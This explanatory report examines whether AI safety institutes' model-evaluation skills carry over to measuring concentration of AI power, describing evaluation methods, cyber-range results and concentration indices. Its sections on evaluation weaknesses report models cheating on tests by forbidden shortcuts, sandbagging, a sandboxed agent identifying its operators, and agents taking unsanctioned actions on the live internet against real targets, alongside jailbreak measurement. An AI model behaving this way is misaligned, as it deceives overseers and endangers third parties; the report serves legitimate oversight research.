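# Whether model-evaluation expertise transfers to measuring concentration of AI power

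## AI safety institutes and the question of measuring power

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Their core work is model evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can get it to do. They also test safeguards, the trained refusals and filters that developers use to stop misuse.

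Another worry, besides dangerous models, is that AI might leave a few people or organisations with far too much power over everyone else. Tracking this requires different measurements. Power monitoring would mean repeatedly recording who owns the computing power, which government bodies use AI and for what, how far AI surveillance has spread, and which companies hold which markets. It is useful only if it shows a change early enough for somebody to act. The safety institutes are an obvious candidate for the job because they specialise in measuring AI, but it is much less clear that knowing how to test a model helps anyone find out who owns the chips it runs on.

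### Two institutes and their changing names

Both institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier, and governments relied largely on developers to learn what the new models could do. The American institute was announced at the summit, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, but it also had a domestic origin in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed days earlier. The order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, states that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The government placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's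 first mandate, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, was to develop science-based benchmarks for assessing risk and to promote good practice, with more than 200 academic, industrial and foreign partners.

The British government renamed its AI safety institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes the change as a shift to a clearer and more focused remit. By the end of that year, the institute's staff had tested more than 30 models, paying particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and models that act against their developers' intentions. Some of its work is less obviously about security. It ran a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants, and its partnership with Google DeepMind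 covers, among other things, the effect of AI on economic activity. Both subjects bear on power, but neither project measures who holds it. The institute's international network has also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body's third name (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2025). It stayed within NIST, according to NIST slides (2025).

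The latest name follows from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government (summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI, in letters, press statements, websites and policy documents. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and it applies the existing legal definition of AI to SI. An "SI system" in an American document of late 2026 is therefore an ordinary AI system, although elsewhere "super intelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

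CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) within two weeks of the order. The American National Standards Institute still used the old name in early September, in its notice *Movers and Shakers* (2026). The new name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Documents that the centre issued as CAISI keep that name.

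### CAISSI's published tasks

NIST's official description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks. They are much the same as those that SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, reported when the centre became CAISI.

Two of them describe testing. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. Two more involve working with others, one with NIST staff and industry on guidelines and voluntary standards, and the other with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence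 agencies on methods and assessments. Another is diplomatic, and has the centre guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help secure US dominance of international standards.

CAISI's remaining task, the most relevant here, is to assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. Evaluators usually measure capabilities, but assessing adoption and competition requires information about buyers, sellers and states. For example, an evaluator can't find out how many companies in Jakarta run a Chinese model by prompting it.

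This was a working priority before the latest change of name. Slides from March 2026 list "track strategic competition between the U.S. and China" as one of the centre's five focus areas (NIST, 2026). They also describe agreements with outside organisations that provide proprietary data to help the centre track AI diffusion, the spread of the technology among users. The centre has also published figures on the adoption of Chinese models. So one institute already has a mandate and some data for studying a question about who holds power in AI.

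However, the mandate covers only the power countries hold relative to one another. None of its six tasks covers how much of American AI is held by a handful of American companies, or what the federal government does with the AI it buys. The centre is also supposed to be industry's primary point of contact within the government, which makes it awkward for the centre to report on the industry's dominance. It is also close to the people who run the state. In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A body that close to the White House could presumably still measure Chinese adoption, but it would find it harder to measure the White House's own use of AI.

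### What concentration of AI power means

Measuring the concentration of AI power requires a definition of it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), the policy researchers Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They consider concentration extreme when AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours warns of a similar end point, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future.

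These definitions describe a catastrophe, and a monitor that waited for one would be useless. It needs to measure the degree to which a few people or organizations control AI, and through it other people's choices, with weak checks on them. The strength of the checks matters as much as how few people are in control. A company with 80% of a market and an alert competition authority is in a different position from one with the same share and a captured regulator. By the crudest economic measure, the world is still far from the extreme. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

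Economic and political concentration need to be measured separately because they require different evidence. Economic power is control over income, assets and things other people cannot do without. Political power is control over binding decisions and the force that backs them. Stead and Hobbs add military power and epistemic power, or control over what people know and believe. Each kind can turn into another. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens productive because workers pay taxes. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI companies came to supply most of the revenue instead, that reason would disappear, and governments could cater mainly to the companies while elections continued. Tracking elections alone would therefore not detect this change.

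The holder of concentrated AI power may be private or public. Heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, and company leaders have relied on boards and executives. Stead and Hobbs see this check on power at risk in both cases, because loyal AI systems could make such people dispensable. But measures that restrain one kind of holder can strengthen the other. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies might make a corporate power grab harder and one by officials easier. Monitoring has the same problem, since a detailed register of private data centres would help both a regulator and a government that wanted to seize them.

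The two can also merge. In a deliberately stylised scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government brings all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. One company supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. It then proposes a merger that would give it 60% of the compute behind US AI systems, and the council's models, which run on its technology, subtly favour its interests. Of these two warning signs, the share of compute would appear in ownership records, while the bias in the advice is a property of the models.

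There are serious reasons to doubt that power will concentrate. AI capabilities may level off, competition may keep strong models available to everyone, and people who hold power today will try hard to keep it from newcomers. 80,000 Hours grants these points and still considers the risk high enough to be very concerning. These doubts are also a decent reason to measure concentration, since a monitor that found power staying dispersed would be useful too.

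A more awkward objection is that some concentration might make the world safer. A sole developer would have no rival to race against, and if fewer people had access to dangerous capabilities, fewer could misuse them. When a safety institute finds that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, the natural response is to restrict access to it. 80,000 Hours notes that such restrictions, if done badly, could leave the most powerful systems with a few executives or officials. Reducing the risk of misuse may therefore increase the concentration of power, and an institute that assessed both would have to weigh one against the other.

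### Four kinds of data

A power monitor would need at least these:

- Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Whoever controls it can decide who else gets to build or use advanced AI.
- Government deployments, or which public bodies use AI and for what. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI that does their work weakens that check.
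- The spread of AI surveillance. A state that can cheaply identify and follow its opponents can break up a movement before it has organised.
- Market shares and adoption. A supplier that customers and governments cannot do without is able to dictate terms and resist regulation.

The four cover much of what Stead and Hobbs describe, but they reveal little about control over what people believe. They would also miss a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition built into a model to serve a particular person or group. They give only indirect evidence of how far a company's unreleased systems are ahead of everyone else's. These gaps are closer to what the institutes already test.

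### Skills, data and authority

Whether evaluation expertise transfers to power monitoring is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Evaluators decide what a test should capture, build the test, and check that the scores measure it. One question is whether they would also know how to estimate a company's stock of chips from incomplete records, or how to tell a large market share from real market power.

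Agreements with developers give the institutes access to models, sometimes before release. It is unclear whether those agreements also provide information about ownership, customers, contracts or the use of AI inside a ministry, and, if they do not, who holds that information.

Third, the institutes' testing relies on voluntary cooperation, but a monitor of AI power may need more authority. It may need an information-gathering power, which is a legal right to demand documents, data or answers, with a penalty for refusal. It may need to use that power on a cloud company that would prefer to keep its customer list private, or on another department of its own government. It would also need the standing to publish a result that its ministers dislike.

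An institute might have the skills but lack everything else the work requires. A competition authority could well be able to compel a company to hand over its files, but lack enough people who can judge what those files reveal about the company's models.

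## How a model evaluation works and what its result shows

Following one evaluation from beginning to end helps show which of the evaluators' skills might carry over. This section uses the UK AI Security Institute's test of biological knowledge because the institute has published both the procedure and the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the procedure, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers two years of tests, gives the results.

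### From a risk to a score

Evaluators first choose a risk and work out the steps by which it could lead to harm, a process called risk modelling. For example, an inexperienced person who wanted to make a dangerous virus would have to understand the science, follow a laboratory protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) and work out why an experiment had failed. A model might help a lot with one of these steps and very little with another, so each needs its own test. Testing the harm itself would be dangerous, so evaluators use safer tasks that require similar skills and ask experts in the field whether these are a fair substitute.

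The evaluators then write the tasks. UK AISI's staff developed two private sets of questions, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. The questions are open-ended. Open answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, but the institute found that they give a much fuller picture of what a model can do. To mark them, somebody has to write a rubric for each question, listing what a correct answer must contain.

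A model's score means little without something to compare it with, so the evaluators also give the questions to people. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. These baselines depend on choices such as whether the experts may use the internet, how long they have, and whether they are paid to try hard. More generous conditions would presumably have raised the 38% biology score and made the models look less impressive.

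The next step, elicitation, means getting the best performance out of the model. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings and build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools or split a job into parts. UK AISI, for example, spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also matched the 25% success rate of a basic one with about 13% as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A score therefore reflects the evaluators' effort as well as the model's ability. To avoid inflating the score, evaluators tune the system on one set of tasks and test it on another.

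The evaluators then run the test, normally ten times per task, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A second language model marks the answers against the rubrics, and human experts also mark some of them to check the automatic marks.

To calculate the uncertainty, or standard error, evaluators first find the share of attempts that succeeded on each task. They then divide the standard deviation of those shares across all the tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ 10, or four percentage points. Halving it takes about 400 tasks, and running the same 100 tasks more often would help much less. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful when several of them draw on the same skill. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute has published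 a statistical framework, HiBayES, for handling such groupings, and another for checking how reliable automatic markers are.

The last step is the report, but evaluators start it before they receive the model. They write down the method, the scoring rules and the expected form of the findings, and have them reviewed. This guards against choosing the analysis after seeing the answers, and saves time when a developer is about to release the model. In the published biology results, models in 2022 scored about 40% below the experts, and the best in 2025 scored about 60% above them, or roughly 61% on a test where the experts got 38%.

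A model's high score on a set of questions doesn't establish that a novice could use its answers. UK AISI therefore plans to screen models first with quick automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the checks and the write-up. A surprising result leads to more intensive work, and eventually to trials with people. In one such trial, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models (the most advanced available) had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Such trials address the worry about novices much more directly than a set of questions does, but they are too slow to run for every capability. In 2024 the institute considered the science not mature enough for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe.

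### Measuring a safeguard by the effort to defeat it

A safeguard test measures how much work it takes to get round a developer's safeguards. The evaluators choose a category of request that the developer's policy forbids, such as help with biological weapons. Expert testers, known as red teamers, then look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They want one that works on many requests in the category and yields answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The result is the amount of expert time they needed to find it.

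AI Security Institute testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined for the trends report, so every developer would have received the same pass-or-fail result. The time testers needed to find one is more informative. For one leading system, they needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute estimates that the second took about 40 times as long.

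I would not read those seven hours as a fixed property of the system, though.

An expert who has found a weakness can't search for it again from scratch, and another expert would bring different ideas, so the test is harder to repeat than a set of questions. A novice would probably take far longer. The number of hours can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours recorded earlier may overstate the protection that remains.

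Developers often report a refusal rate instead. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with the collection can repeat the measurement and use it to compare models. But the rate covers only attacks already in the collection, and an attacker needs only one working attack that isn't in it.

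More capable models are not reliably better protected. UK AISI analysed data from a public competition in which people attacked AI systems, and found that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The amount of work the developer had put into defences mattered more. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to protect, because a user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters.

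### The cyber results of 2026

The trends report gives a baseline for cyber capabilities. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of tasks suited to a cybersecurity apprentice, and by 2025 they completed half. The length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. But on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, most of them could complete only the easiest of the first three stages.

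These results are now badly out of date. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores on the institute's suite of 95 narrow tasks. On average, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%. The gap between the first two is probably too small to rank them, but GPT-5.4 was clearly behind.

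In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and expected better results with a larger budget, because performance was still improving at that limit. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also beat a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10.

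UK AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of an invented company doing sensitive research. The work took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. This one had none, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the technical report by the institute's cyber team, gives the aim as testing whether a model can discover an attack path for itself. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

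| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before, and it had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer.

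Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. Because every run used the same network, more runs like these would let us estimate the success rate on Zero Energy more precisely but wouldn't tell us much about a different company's defences.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes flaws and simplifications in the set-up. The models began with more access to internal systems than the designers had intended, although they had no login details. The test therefore measured what an attacker can do with a foothold better than it measured breaking in from outside. The next version will test the two separately. The network also had no cloud systems or real users, and nobody was watching it and responding to the attack. However, the institute calls the results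 "a floor, not a ceiling", because more time or better prompting might reveal further abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, might also do better under those conditions.

In September, the security company Irregular reported less dramatic findings in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model consistently found serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and its score for evading detection, 52%, was practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two evaluators' findings are compatible because "hardened" can describe very different networks. A reader who sees only the headline from either test could misjudge what GPT-6 Astra can do.

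### Why this kind of measurement works

Despite these difficulties, evaluators have advantages that most people who study society lack. They have direct access to what they are studying, or at least to a copy of it through the developer's interface. They can also reset the network and run the test again. The twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra started from the same position, and nothing the model did in one run could affect the next.

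They can also change one condition at a time. UK AISI ran three models on one network, so it could attribute much of the difference in results to the models. In its research on persuasion, it gave open models of different sizes the same additional training, then measured how far conversations with each one shifted people's political attitudes. Larger models were more persuasive, and because the training was the same, the researchers could attribute the difference to size.

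Finally, evaluators can often score the result against a known answer. In many cyber tests, the model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a computer system. The designers know the string, so a program can check the model's answer. Biology answers are harder to score, but experts can still agree in advance on what a good one contains.

Researchers studying a market or a government can't count on any of these advantages. An economist who wants to know how a merger affected the supply of chips has only one merger to study and can't rerun the year without it. The companies involved may be the only ones who know the true figures.

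### What the score leaves out

The Zero Energy test shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a certain kind of network. It doesn't show who owns the model, who uses it, whom they use it on, or who could stop them. The results would be the same whether OpenAI sold the model to everyone or supplied it to a single ministry.

According to Thesis9, OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests and reserves a more permissive version for a smaller group of approved security users. The median cost of $168 is therefore what an attack costs someone who already has the model without its safeguards. Anyone else would first need OpenAI's permission. A monitor would need the company's customer records to find out who has that permission and whether any government agency does, since more runs on the range would not show this.

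The trends report leaves out even the names of the models and their developers, because its purpose is to show the general direction of progress. That is reasonable for a report on capabilities, but a reader can't use it to work out which company has which ability. It does put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. By July 2026 the institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. These gaps give some indication of how long the leading companies keep an ability to themselves, at least for models they have released.

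### Known weaknesses and the institutes' replies

The most basic problem, which also affects measures of power, is construct validity, the degree to which a test captures what it is meant to capture. Finding a flag is a stand-in for the ability to attack real organisations, and not always a good one. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that flag-finding challenges tend to be unrealistic and too simple, and that they represent defensive monitoring poorly. The AI Security Institute built its cyber ranges partly to fix this. The ranges are more realistic, but as of July 2026 the institute acknowledged that they still lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. Work outside the laboratory can supply some of what is missing. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes a programme exploring the use of frontier models to defend public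 bodies.

Cheating makes test results less valid. A model may find the flag by a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test, and so appear to have a skill it never used. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model examined attempted this at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

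To catch cheating, the institute checks the records of each run, by hand and with an automated monitor, before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected its published figures. But the monitor can miss cases, and the checking takes time that evaluators may not have before a release. Cheating has already seriously affected a test of GPT-5.6 Sol by another evaluator, METR.

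A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. The worst version is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms and so hides a dangerous ability. Models can do this when told to. For the trends report, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming on its own initiative, though a few noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The search could only catch what the models wrote down. The institute has also tried detectors that read a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task.

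Hiding the test from the model is difficult. In April 2026 the institute reported on an AI agent that it had placed in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In late July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' filters off, to see what the models could do in the conditions a capable attacker would have. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which records 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. The agents had targeted real people and organisations,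 without success and with no known harm. The institute published an account of its security changes in October. It kept internet access off for Zero Energy in November, which is safer but removes something a real attacker would have.

Its statisticians have been working to make tests cheaper and results more stable. One open-source tool, optstop, keeps running a test where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. Other work shows that the limit on computing power changes both an agent's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress, so a report needs to state the limit along with the score. Evaluators from several countries met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up common practices.

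Better statistics can't make up for missing access. In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Security Institute asked developers for a version of each model without trained refusals, the ability to turn safeguards off, and a way to train the model further. It also asked for guarantees that they would not log the tests, because logs would show developers its questions. Developers have let it disable their filters as a trusted partner. But according to the trends report, it often could not train models further, and in the cheating study it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The institute needs developers' consent for such access, even when it is checking their safety claims.

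## How concentration of power can be turned into a measurement

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or ideology. They define the concept, decide which actors to study, choose indicators (observable quantities that stand in for the concept), collect values, combine them, and check whether the result captures what they meant. The same steps could produce a measure of concentrated power, and most of them would be familiar to evaluators. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testing generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and that evaluators should learn from social scientists.

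### Defining the concept

Wallach and colleagues distinguish a broad idea from its explicit definition, and both from the instrument used to measure it, such as a questionnaire or a scoring rule. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might define "demeaning" as a list of patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and count how often each appears. People who know nothing about software can still debate whether the list is right.

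It is harder to agree on what counts as concentration of power than on whether a model passed a test. People with opposite politics can agree on whether a model found a hidden string in a computer network, but they may disagree on whether a government that takes control of its country's AI companies has concentrated power or brought private power under democratic control.

Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration at least divides the problem into three parts. An actor's share of AI chips might indicate how much power it has acquired, and the disappearance of alternative suppliers might indicate that its power is entrenched. The disempowerment of everyone else would probably be the hardest part to observe, since people who can no longer resist may stop trying.

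### Choosing the actors

Economists usually summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squared shares of all holders:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one holder's share in per cent. A single holder gives 10,000, five equal holders give 2,000, and very many tiny holders give nearly zero. Squaring makes large holders count for more, so one holder with 20% adds 400 points, while twenty holders with 1% each together add 20.

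Suppose five owners hold 25%, 18%, 12%, 10% and 6% of a country's AI compute, and many tiny holders share the remaining 29%. The squares of the five largest shares are 625, 324, 144, 100 and 36, so the HHI is about 1,229. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which explains how American authorities assess mergers, classes a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, so this one falls well short. Real ownership is more lopsided than in this example, since three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs.

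If one government can direct all five owners, they can be counted as a single holder with a 71% share, which alone contributes 5,041 points to the index. Although no chips have changed hands, the index rises as it would in a merger. Combining shares a and b raises it by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount. The five owners make ten pairs, which together add 3,812 points. Under the guideline, an increase of more than 100 points is significant.

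| What the monitor assumes | HHI |
|---|---|
| Five separate owners | 1,229 |
| Five separate owners, each with a share one-fifth larger than recorded | 1,770 |
| One government directs the three largest | 3,161 |
| One government directs all five | 5,041 |
| The largest owner splits its holding equally between two subsidiaries, each counted as an owner | 917 |

Bad data would therefore matter less than the choice of whom to count as the holder. Even if the records understated all five shares by a lot, the index would stay below 1,800. Whether to count the government as the holder is a political judgement that the law may not settle. A government might be able to requisition data centres in a war but have no control over who rents them in peacetime, and the formula can't represent control that exists only in some circumstances. Evaluators rarely have this difficulty, because the developer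 gives them a specific model to test.

The last row of the table shows that an owner could easily appear smaller by rearranging its holdings. A monitor would have to trace subsidiaries to whoever ultimately controls them. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of such methods, also warns that the HHI leaves out coalitions and an actor's position in a network.

Shares of a company can mislead in the same way. Take a company whose three shareholders have 51%, 25% and 24% of the votes, where a majority decides. The HHI of their holdings is 3,802, but the largest shareholder wins every vote. In a second company, with holdings of 49%, 49% and 2%, the HHI is higher, at 4,806, but any two shareholders can outvote the third, so all three have equal voting power. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) analyses a measure that squares shares of voting power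 instead of shares of holdings. This measure gives 10,000 for the first company and 3,333 for the second, reversing their order.

Economists also have reservations about the HHI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites work showing that American product markets became more concentrated nationally between 1990 and 2014 while local markets became less so. It also relays the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power. The HHI would be the same whether a company had grown by buying its rivals or by making a better product. How concentrated a market appears also depends on the formula used. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the network of compute and hardware firms a Gini coefficient of 0.881, where 1 is maximum inequality, but an HHI equivalent to only 540 points.

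### Choosing indicators: the AI Power Disparity Index

A share of compute is at most a resource for exercising power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that would go further than compute shares. A research centre run jointly by Carnegie Mellon University and NIST partly supported the work.

The proposal starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Power is then a relation between two actors, and the index would describe each relation by six things:

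- Bases are the resources A could use, such as data, money or chips.
- Means are the ways A uses them, for example by passing a law or funding research.
- Scope covers the parts of B's behaviour that A can affect.
- Degree is how far A changes the probability of each action B might take.
- Cost to A is what it takes to exert the influence.
- Cost to B is what B gives up by complying.

The last entry needs more work because the main text defines it as the cost of complying, while the caption to the paper's diagram defines it as the cost of refusing. A ministry that depends on one AI supplier might find it easy to comply with the supplier's terms but ruinous to refuse them, so the two definitions could give opposite impressions of the same relation.

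Degree would be even harder to measure. Suppose a ministry had a 50% chance of renewing a contract and the supplier's lobbying raised it to 90%. The degree is 40 percentage points, but nobody observes the 50%. An evaluator can measure a prompt's effect on a model by running the model with and without it, but can't rerun the ministry's decision without the lobbying.

Kim and colleagues begin with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These make 12 directed relations, because A's power over B differs from B's power over A. With six entries for each relation, the index has 72 entries. Dividing the technology sector into ten companies, a possibility the paper mentions, would produce 156 relations and 936 entries. Many of the entries would need several indicators.

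The index is still only a framework. It has no weights yet, and its authors did not test it on data. They present their work as the first of ten steps in a handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. To choose the indicators, they recommend a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the answers settle. Anonymity is useful here because some participants would have power over others. For example, a charity's representative might hesitate to contradict a company that funds the field.

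The proposal also covers only what theorists call episodic power, meaning power that somebody exercises. An early warning would need to include capacities that nobody has used yet. The "bases" entry covers some of these, but a government's unused legal authority to seize a data centre could easily go unrecorded.

### Collecting values that somebody may be hiding

Incomplete records are normal in this work, so a monitor needs a rule for handling them. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) offers one. Its AI Pluralism Index uses public evidence to score developers on how far the people affected by AI can shape it, and the paper reports pilot results. Where evidence is missing, the index gives three scores. The lowest counts each unknown item as 0, the highest counts each as 1, and the middle one averages only the known items. For example, if six of ten items are known and their values add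 up to 4.5, the lowest score is 0.45, the highest is 0.85, and the middle one is 0.75.

Mushkani recommends using the lowest score for buying decisions, which sensibly penalises a developer that documents nothing. In a measure of power, using the lowest figure would instead encourage concealment, because an owner that hid its chips would look weak if the monitor counted unknown holdings as zero. The highest plausible figure therefore deserves more attention.

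A statute shows whether a legislature is allowed to investigate the executive, but someone who knows the country has to judge whether it does so in practice. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, collects judgements like this from more than 4,200 experts. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns them into estimates.

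About five experts independently rate each country for each year. For one question, they rate freedom from political killings from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). Many states hide such killings, so the experts work from incomplete evidence. They also interpret the scale differently, so what one expert calls "somewhat respected" another may call "mostly respected". A simple average would mix differences between experts with real differences between countries.

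V-Dem's statistical model instead supposes that each country has a true value, z, on a continuous scale. An expert perceives z with some error, whose typical size is σ, and then picks a category according to personal thresholds, τ. The probability of a rating of k is

P(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z)/σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

where F can be the cumulative normal curve, τₖ is the top of category k and τₖ₋₁ is the bottom. For example, let z be 0.5 and σ be 1. An expert who starts calling freedom "mostly respected" (a rating of 3) at 0 will give a 3 or higher 69% of the time. A stricter one, who starts at 0.8, will do so 38% of the time. Their ratings often differ although they are looking at the same country and are equally accurate.

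To estimate the thresholds, V-Dem needs experts to rate some of the same things. Experts on the same country already do, but ratings mostly don't overlap across countries, so V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country. It also gives many experts vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries that require no local knowledge. If one expert consistently rates the vignettes lower than others do, the model can adjust for that expert's strictness. The model also gives more weight to experts with smaller errors.

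The output is a best estimate and an interval that contains 68% of the probability. Adding experts narrows the interval. In a simplified case where every expert has average reliability and the thresholds are known, the standard deviation is about 0.71 with one expert and 0.41 with five. V-Dem's figures for the nineteenth century are so uncertain partly because most countries have only one rater for that period.

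V-Dem researchers tried a version of their model in which each year's value depended on the year before. Every expert had put Germany in the lowest category during the Holocaust, but this version raised the estimates for those years because the country's scores after the war were good. A monitor of AI power would be looking for this kind of abrupt change, and a model that smooths its figures could hide a seizure of power until well after it had happened.

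V-Dem's intervals reflect disagreement between experts and the experts' estimated reliability. The model allows for experts' differing thresholds but largely assumes that they have no bias in common. If a state deceived all five experts in the same way, they would agree, and V-Dem would publish a narrow interval around the wrong value.

### Combining the values and checking the result

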